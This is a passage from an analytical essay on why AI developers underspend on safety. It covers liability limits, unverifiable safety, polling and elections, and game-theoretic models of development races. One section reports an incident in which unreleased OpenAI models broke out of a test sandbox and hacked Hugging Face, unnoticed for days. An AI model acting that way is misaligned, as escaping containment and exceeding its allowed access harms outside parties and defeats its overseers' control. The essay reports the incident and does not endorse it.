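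That result matters more for deciding how long to delay AI than for deciding how much to spend. A safety measure that costs only money doesn't delay the cures, but one that delays a model by five years also delays any medicine the model would have produced. Jones's case for spending is therefore most convincing for research and safeguards that hardly slow development, and less convincing for long pauses, unless the risk is high and the pause greatly reduces it.

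Even allowing for these objections, the present level of spending does not look generous. The justified amount falls below 0.1% of GDP only if the risk is very small, the spending is very ineffective, or some combination of the two. The objections do make Jones's higher figures unreliable as targets. His calculation also concerns a society that would suffer the whole loss, while a company decides what to spend based on its own share of that loss.

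### What else the chips could earn

When a developer is short of chips, safety research costs it more than the price of the chips used. Anthropic states in its S-1 that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, so a chip used for safety could usually have served a paying customer instead. If customers accounted for no more than 38% of compute spending in the third quarter, about $3.8 billion of compute brought in $17 billion of revenue, or around $4.50 for each dollar spent. Moving $100 million of compute from safety research to customers might therefore have brought in another $450 million. This estimate uses average revenue, and the next customer would probably pay less than earlier ones, but the lost revenue is clearly larger than the cost of the chips.

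Capability research also uses chips that could serve customers, and Anthropic gives it far more compute than safety research, but a better model will earn money later. Safety research sometimes earns money too, as when it made GPT-3 follow instructions. When its main effect is to protect strangers from a rare disaster, the developer gives up revenue now and gets little of it back. This would be true even if the developer had no competitors, since a monopolist could also use its chips to serve more customers.

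### Harm larger than the company

The earlier example of a $2 million safeguard showed that a developer can lose money by preventing harm to others. Courts can correct this by making the developer pay for the damage. But a developer can lose no more than it has, and limited liability means its shareholders can usually lose no more than they invested. Once the damage exceeds what the developer owns, greater harm doesn't increase what it can be made to pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

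Suppose a measure costs $300 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion harm by 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 0.3% to 0.2%. The expected benefit to society is:

0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The measure is worth more than three times its cost. Now suppose the company's owners would lose everything in such a disaster, and that everything they have in it is worth $100 billion. Their expected benefit is:

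0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million

The company declines because it would pay $300 million to gain $100 million. It would make the same choice even if it estimated the risk perfectly, had no rivals and expected certain punishment. It would break even only if it had $300 billion to lose.

The gap widens as disasters get worse. If the harm were $10 trillion, the measure would be worth $10 billion to society but only $100 million to the company. A start-up worth $1 billion would gain only $1 million, so developers with less to lose have less reason to be careful. If the disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to sue the developer.

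In practice, the incentive would be even weaker, because victims might be unable to prove in court which model an attacker used, or that a safer one would have refused. If the company in the example expects only a 30% chance of having to pay, and would otherwise keep its value, the measure is worth $30 million to it. If a company failed, suppliers and other creditors might also compete with the victims for its remaining assets. Anthropic, for example, reported $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments in its amended filing.

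Limited liability does less to explain why developers underspend on preventing ordinary failures. If the $100 billion company has to pay for $5 billion of damage from a faulty model, it can easily cover the claim and has good reason to prevent another. People who run AI companies also have more at stake in a $1 trillion disaster than their shares, since they and their families would live through it, and many investors own other businesses that it would damage. But these losses are still far smaller than the harm to everyone else. Changes to liability law, such as requiring insurance, could narrow the gap.

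### Safety that buyers cannot see

Customers might pay for safety if they could recognise it. A hospital or bank, for example, has its own reasons to want a model that resists attack. But a buyer who tries two models for a week learns which writes better code and almost nothing about which would fail once in ten million uses. The developers' claims don't help the buyer choose, because both will say their model is safe.

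Suppose 1,000 business customers would each pay an extra $100,000 a year for a model they knew to be safer. They would pay $100 million in total for work that costs $60 million, so both sides could gain. But if the customers cannot check the work and think there is a 50% chance that the developer did it, they offer $50,000 each, or $50 million in total. An honest developer would lose $10 million, while one that skipped the work would keep the whole $50 million. As customers realise this, they offer still less. The economist George Akerlof described the same process in 1970 for used cars, where sellers know about faults that buyers can't see.

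Customers can learn little from a developer's past record, because a developer that skips safeguards against rare disasters will usually have a clean one too. Spending on safety would be a more useful signal if customers could verify it, but they mostly have to trust the company. According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, an auditor of compute would have to establish that the chips it can see do what the company claims and that the company has no others hidden elsewhere. Both are hard to establish. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. That may be enough to detect a large amount of secret capability research, but if it means 6% of all compute, the possible error is as large as the safety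 share that Anthropic reported. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk staff, which could make its figures more credible, though buyers would still have to decide whether the spending had achieved anything.

### Rewards for launching

Individual managers make the choices about safety, and they respond to their own rewards as well as the company's overall interest. A manager can point to a launch's date, team and sales figures, but not to an accident that a delay prevented. Colleagues cannot tell whether the delay prevented an accident or only cost the company money because the model would have been harmless anyway.

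A hypothetical product manager expects to stay for two years and will receive a $200,000 bonus for launching on time. A safety measure would delay the launch by a month and lower the annual chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Even if a disaster would cost the manager $10 million in shares and future pay, two years of protection are worth only about $20,000 to the manager. The manager therefore has a strong personal reason to oppose the measure, even when it would benefit shareholders.

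A company with no rivals can still neglect safety, because it may promote the people who launch products and overlook those who prevented something from going wrong. When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since OpenAI was also competing with other developers at the time.

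### Why some developers pay anyway

Companies that followed these incentives exactly would do almost nothing that helped only outsiders, but Anthropic has done more. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the company's record. Amodei replied by listing safety steps that had cost it commercially, including supporting a California AI safety law, delaying Mythos, blocking biology questions very broadly and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

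Calvin listed evidence to the contrary, including $500 billion of deals for compute, a team designing the company's own chips and heavy internal spending to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business. Mowshowitz agrees that the safety steps were expensive for Anthropic, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced it to take several of them. The two lists are compatible, because a fast-growing company can spend more on safety every year while safety remains a small share of its spending.

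Developers spend this extra money partly because some founders and employees care about strangers, or believe that they themselves could die in an AI catastrophe. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a charter that commits the company to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Employees can also threaten to leave, and public pressure may make a company willing to spend more.

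Amodei's own reasoning, however, limits how much Anthropic should spend on safety. He argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that careful development is possible, and that this works much better if the company stays at the frontier. On that view, a safety measure so expensive that Anthropic fell behind would be self-defeating, however much harm it prevented directly. The limit depends on how much the company thinks it can spend without falling behind, and the people who make that judgement also profit from keeping up.

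## Does public concern make developers pay for safety?

An older explanation for neglected safety is that people who see no danger will not pay for costly precautions. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy expected in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that AI researchers of the time would adopt only low-cost precautions. Concern has since spread to most Americans. If lack of concern had been the main obstacle, developers should by now be spending much more on safety.

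### How concern spread

GovAI, a research centre that studies AI policy, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 (GovAI, 2019). After reading a short explanation of AI, 41% supported developing it and 22% opposed it. The other 37% took neither side, so many people apparently had no firm opinion.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training for six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), about 60% of people in one poll supported the pause, and 61% of Americans in another believed that AI poses risks to humanity. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After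 a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it that July. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed the next year, only about 40% agreed.

Most people agreed with these warnings when a pollster read them out, but rarely thought about them otherwise. In spring 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI day to day. In the same survey, 70% wanted the government to regulate AI roughly as it regulates medicines.

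AI researchers were divided when a 2023 survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them what pace of progress over the next five years would be best for humanity. Of those who answered, 15.6% chose "much faster" and 4.8% chose "much slower". Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that researchers often worried about misuse, but most did not worry about AI threatening human existence.

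### Opinion in late 2026

Many Americans are now concerned about the pace of AI development. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

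In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% "very" and 35% "somewhat". More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

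How far negative views of AI outnumber positive ones depends partly on the choices pollsters offer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle option, 37% took it, while 52% said they were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% more excited than concerned.

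Concern about AI ending humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

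American worry about AI is also unusual. In 34 of 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Developers sell in many of those countries, so pressure from worried Americans comes from only part of their market.

### Worry, priority and price

Making AI safer takes money and time, but polls that measure only worry provide little evidence of whether people will pay more or wait longer for a safer product. A person can worry about AI but care more about other problems, and someone who ranks AI among their top concerns may still refuse to do either.

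*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost as many said the same about protecting workers. People could give several goals the top rating, so these answers don't show which goal they would give up for another. When a Politico poll asked for people's biggest concern about AI, 29% named higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*.

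*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which might move them to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst. Politicians who want worried people's votes therefore have reason to promise protection for workers and children. A developer could fully meet those demands without spending anything on preventing a loss of control.

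Most Americans say they would accept slower progress. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. When asked what US companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. In a series of choices between policies, mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. The institute campaigns on AI safety, which could have biased its questions, but the similar Quinnipiac result makes bias a less likely explanation for the finding.

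Choice experiments make people weigh several features of a policy at once. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in several countries to judge hypothetical rules that differed in three ways: whether they favoured innovation or safety, whether governments or companies enforced them, and whether they were national or international. People generally preferred safety, most strongly if they saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. But none of the three features was a price, and people who don't expect to benefit from innovation may not see slowing it as a loss.

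### What people would pay

A paid experiment comes closer to measuring willingness to pay, the most people would pay for a safeguard. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants could use a personalised AI service that might leak their data, and they bid money for a label guaranteeing that it would not. If a leak had a 30% chance of happening and would cost someone $10, for example, the guarantee would be worth about $3. The average bid was close to the value given by this kind of calculation, and people who chose to use the AI bid more than that value.

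That result suggests developers can charge for some kinds of safety. But the label promised perfect protection, which real safety labels can rarely do, and the harm would have fallen on the buyer. People who pay to protect their own data might not pay to prevent an attack on strangers.

People say they would pay little for AI itself. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked what people would pay for AI agents for various tasks. The median ranged from $2 a month for emotional support to $8.99 for help at work. Each step up in trust in AI was associated with 52% higher odds of being willing to pay something, but trust had no clear effect on the amount. A safety surcharge of more than a few dollars a month would be large compared with these sums.

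People's support can also fall quickly once a question mentions a price. In the Politico poll, 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it added $50. The question was about paying for more AI, and many people who refuse that might still pay for safer AI. But the poll does show that a cost of $60 a year can remove more than a third of a policy's supporters.

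Economic models give far higher figures. Jones's figure of $5,000 a year per person for removing a 1% risk of extinction is about $417 a month. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a hypothetical planner acting for the whole population would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. These models calculate what people should pay if they value their lives in a certain way, and nobody has offered such amounts.

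Small payments could make a difference if enough people made them. If 100 million subscribers each paid an extra $1 a month, they would raise $1.2 billion a year, half of the upper estimate given earlier for Anthropic's annual spending on compute for safety research. But each subscriber's $12 a year would have no noticeable effect on the risk, and people who paid nothing would get the same protection. A reasonable person could therefore vote for a rule that costs everyone $12 a year but decline to pay that amount alone.

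### Customers

Public concern can affect a company's budget through customers, employees, investors and the voters who elect lawmakers. Customers have so far given developers little reason to spend more on protecting outsiders. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse. Gallup found a similar pattern across countries, which it called the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid of what AI would do in the future.

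Customers have changed what developers do, but sometimes by getting them to loosen safeguards. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter for Claude Fable 5 and planned an alternative to storing business customers' data, and both changes eased burdens that customers had noticed. Customers notice a refused request or a privacy problem immediately, but they can't see the attack that a safeguard prevented.

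A boycott would have to be large to outweigh these complaints. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year and a safety filter reduces its revenue by 5%, or $1 billion. If 1% of its customers left because it had no filter, it would lose only $200 million, so it would still earn more without one. Customers who left might also move to a rival that was no safer.

Public distrust gives developers another reason to pay for safety. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If trust makes people more willing to pay for AI, a company could gain sales by earning it. But buyers can't easily check whether a model is safe, so advertising may win their trust more cheaply than better safeguards would.

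### Employees

Frontier developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers, so a threat to resign can hurt a company more than losing many subscriptions. Employees also know things about a company's safety work that customers do not.

In the clearest recent case of staff pressure affecting how money is spent, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a second $25 million he had planned to give to Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology executives and investors. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that he did so partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. The withdrawal reduced funding for the industry's political campaign but did not fund any new safeguards.

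Employees have limited influence if they disagree with each other, and the surveys of researchers suggest that many do. The most worried may also refuse to work for a frontier developer or resign in protest, as Jan Leike did at OpenAI. A resignation attracts public attention but removes someone who was arguing for safety inside the company.

### Investors

Investors have a financial reason to care about disasters if they own shares in many companies. Imagine a pension fund with $1 billion in an AI developer and $99 billion in other businesses. A safety measure would lower the value of the developer's shares by 1%, which costs the fund $10 million. The measure also lowers by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a disaster that would destroy a fifth of the fund's other holdings. The expected gain is:

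0.1% × 20% × $99 billion = $19.8 million

The fund should support the measure. A founder with nearly all their wealth in the developer would lose 1% of it to prevent a 0.1% chance of losing everything, so they would oppose the measure on financial grounds. Founders often have more control over the developer than a fund with a small holding.

There is less evidence of pressure from investors than from employees. Investors helped finance Leading the Future, and Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, gave money to candidates of both parties who took the risks of AI seriously. These were attempts to influence politicians, and neither involved shareholders telling a developer to spend more on safety.

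### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI caused the kind of accident that safety researchers had long predicted. OpenAI was testing how well some unreleased models could hack. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that the models escaped onto the internet and used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI's employees did not direct the attack and did not notice it for several days.

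Hugging Face reported the breach, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security failure, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had turned to misaligned strategies, ones OpenAI did not intend, to solve hard tasks. It called the attack the most severe activity of this kind it had identified from its models. The model most responsible was for internal use only, so a safety test just before public release would have come too late.

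This incident was evidence of danger, yet it made little difference to some measures of public opinion, perhaps because so many people were already worried. In February, five months before the attack, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who said this at 63%. AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%. The two surveys offered different answer choices, so comparing them could miss a modest change, and YouGov did find concern rising in September. But in Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September.

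Companies reacted within days, though much of their effort went into influencing policy. On July 24 many of them, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later. On July 27 dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open-source AI tools for defending against hackers, which may protect potential victims such as Hugging Face. Neither the letter nor the alliance required developers to test their own models more carefully or delay their release.

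### The November 2026 elections

Voters can avoid paying alone, because a law can make every developer bear the same cost. By mid-October, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates of both parties in the 2026 US elections, according to Curi. The donors included AI researchers, one of them at OpenAI. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million. On the other side, Leading the Future still had more than $31 million at midyear and supported more than 40 candidates. Groups that wanted faster AI development spent less than their opponents had expected.

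Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's political groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. Both can be true, since a group can back candidates who would have won anyway. Because Democrats did so well that year, it is hard to tell how much of the pro-safety groups' success came from their message or their money.

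Many voters also had no obvious way to vote for safer AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Someone who wanted stricter rules could easily have chosen a candidate based on prices, healthcare or immigration instead.

The elections may still affect developers' budgets. Transformer considered strong AI legislation much more likely after the results, although the legislation would need the signature of President Trump, who has opposed slowing AI down for fear of losing ground to China. After a month, the elections had changed who would write the rules but had not yet obliged any developer to spend more on safety. Even a majority as large as 86% may wait years for a law, and companies can influence its wording in the meantime.

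### Do companies profit from talk of danger?

Some critics think developers encourage public fear because it helps them. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accuses AI firms of seeking more influence over regulation and using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. The motive is plausible because many safety rules have fixed costs. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million spends 50%. Warnings can also advertise a product, since a model that could threaten civilisation must be very capable.

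But self-interest doesn't explain all of the warnings. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but so did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent AI scientists who don't run competing companies. OpenAI and Google also signed the July letter against banning open-weight models, even though a ban would have removed many of their cheaper competitors. Nvidia has a commercial motive for opposing a ban, because it sells chips to people who run open models, so its position deserves the same suspicion.

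A company's motive is also weak evidence of whether its warning is true. OpenAI's models did break into Hugging Face, regardless of who gained from the publicity. Ahmed's criticism is more useful for judging particular proposals. A company trying to drive out smaller rivals would be more likely to support an expensive licence for every developer than a rule that exempts small developers and makes the largest ones submit to independent testing.

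Some AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September while their companies continued to build more powerful models. They may be insincere, or they may believe that a company that slowed down alone would lose its lead to a less careful rival without making the world safer.

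## Why can a race make careful developers cut safety?

A developer can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still gain by speeding up. For example, in a hypothetical game, two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. A careful winner never causes a disaster, but a fast winner causes one with probability *p*, which leaves both developers with nothing.

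Suppose *p* is 20%. A fast developer facing a careful rival wins 80% of the time and avoids disaster in 80% of those wins, so it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful developer expects | 50 | 20 |
| A fast developer expects | 64 | 40 |

Each developer expects to earn more by being fast, whatever its rival does, so both choose speed and expect 40 each. They would expect 50 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though each developer fully counts its own loss from a disaster. A developer that speeds up against a careful rival gains 14 and costs the rival 30, but it has no financial reason to care about the rival's loss.

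The result depends on how dangerous haste is. Against a careful rival, being fast pays if:

80 × (1 − *p*) > 50, which means *p* < 37.5%

Against a fast rival, it pays if:

50 × (1 − *p*) > 20, which means *p* < 60%

Whatever its rival does, a developer does better by being fast below 37.5% and by being careful above 60%. Between those values, each developer does best by copying the other. Both careful and both fast are then Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

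In that middle range, one overconfident rival is enough to start a race. Suppose the true value of *p* is 50%, but the rival believes it is 30% and so hurries. A developer that knows the true value now expects 20 from being careful and 25 from being fast, so it hurries too. If both had been careful, it would have expected 50.

### Rivals, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race that, like the real one, can have more than two developers, each choosing how much safety to give up. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It then builds a working AI with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, teams differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes who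 wins.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity also matters in the two-developer game, where the loser gets nothing even if the winner's AI is safe. If a rival's safe win were worth 60 to the loser and *p* were 20%, a developer facing a careful rival would expect 80 from being careful and 76 from being fast, so both could stay careful.

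The mathematics is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of races that the team would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

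*s* × *e* ÷ µ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 50%, and five teams each choose 20%. With half the enmity, two teams each choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
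|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When all capabilities are public, the leading team is only as safe as its lead allows. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3 over the second team, it chooses a safety level of 30% and causes a disaster 70% of the time. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones cut safety, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. Keeping capabilities private is therefore usually safer than making them public, although the last row shows an exception when enmity is low and cutting safety has a large effect on who wins.

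Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The result about information depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Under this rule, even a slight lead guarantees a win, so two teams that know they are evenly matched have an extreme incentive to give up safety.

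### When a small lead matters less

Research involves luck, and a slightly weaker team sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states developing a dangerous military technology. As before, safety reduces performance one for one, but a lead in performance now only improves the odds:

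chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. Races with a higher *m* are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then improves a state's chance of winning much more.

The effect of knowing rivals' capabilities also depends on how much luck affects who wins. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless a tiny lead can settle the race, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about openness thus applies mainly to races that a tiny lead can settle.

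Uncertainty about a rival's progress can lead developers to press on despite safety concerns, as it did with the atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb. Albert Einstein, who had supported the project, later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

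Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. The more overall safety depends on the loser, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state's precautions slow only that state but make both safer. This version describes AI better than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster, since a company in second place can still release a harmful system. However, the states in the model choose their safety level only once and can't respond as the race unfolds.

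### Falling behind, and how far off the finish is

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or it can build either the most powerful version it knows how to make or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state better odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well.

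A state that is far behind, or that only moderately dislikes the leader, waits. A capable state that is slightly behind a bitter enemy gambles by cutting safety, which may push the leader into taking risks too. In that case, the danger falls if the weaker state catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this with a running race. Runners who are far behind give up and those who are level may win honestly, but a runner who is slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner. The researchers think Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might.

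These conclusions hold only if waiting makes the technology safer. If some risks appear only after people use a system, a state that waits loses its place in the race and learns less than it would in the model.

The distance to the finish also matters. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, simulated a population of developers who copy whichever strategy earns more. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one but may suffer a disaster. If the finish is near, everyone does better with safe development once the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, but safe development spreads only when that probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*).

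For developers that gain 50% in speed by ignoring safety, those thresholds are a 33% and a 78% risk of disaster. Between these levels, copying one another leads developers to ignore safety, which leaves them all worse off. In one simulation with a 75% risk of disaster, the unsafe strategy made up 81% of long-run behaviour, and with a 90% risk it disappeared. The harmful range is wider in larger groups, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

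In a long race, the final prize matters less than the income along the way. A developer can start safe and then copy its rival's last move, which works well even if outsiders rarely catch unsafe work. In a short race, a rival that cuts safety gains a decisive lead before the developer can respond. Han and colleagues infer that announcing powerful AI is close could make developers less careful. In their model, however, developers only imitate past success, while real companies can foresee a disaster and negotiate to avoid it.

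### The number of firms and their resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Safety reduces the chance that the AGI causes a catastrophe. In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

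The model has a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm can expect to gain from building the AI. Above it, the expected value is negative, and firms race anyway. Invented numbers show why they might. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe costs it 300, and whichever AI comes first has a 30% chance of causing one:

- If the firm wins, it expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20.
- If a rival wins, the firm expects −0.3 × 300 = −90.

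The firm would rather nobody built the AI, because then it would lose nothing. But if rivals will build it anyway, the firm would rather win than lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls conditions like these the "suicide region", where competition forces firms to deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect a loss.

This also suggests why the head of a company might call for limits on AI while investing billions in it. Bueno de Mesquita says firms may support common rules because such rules ease the pressure to sacrifice safety (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

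Giving every firm more resources always brings the AI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra resources make the AI safer when there are fewer firms than a critical number, presumably because each firm has something valuable to protect, and more dangerous when there are more. Limiting every developer's supply of chips could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms and improve it in one with many.

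*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that when competitors are alike, a higher price for compute makes them safer only if extra resources increase performance faster than they increase safety. It also finds that subsidizing the most careful competitor usually improves overall safety if that competitor is much more safety-conscious than the rest, but often reduces it if the difference is small.

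All these results depend on how much extra money increases speed and how much it increases safety. Nobody has measured either effect for frontier AI, so the models can show that a critical number of firms may exist, but not what that number is.

### When firms can slow down together

Firms can watch one another and change speed, which gives them a chance to cooperate. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, representing the progress of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

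A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5. Racing adds 0.5 to a firm's speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 of profit growth. Fudenberg and Koh compare these numbers with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, rising risk does.

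| Effective hazard | General condition | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not a permanent race |

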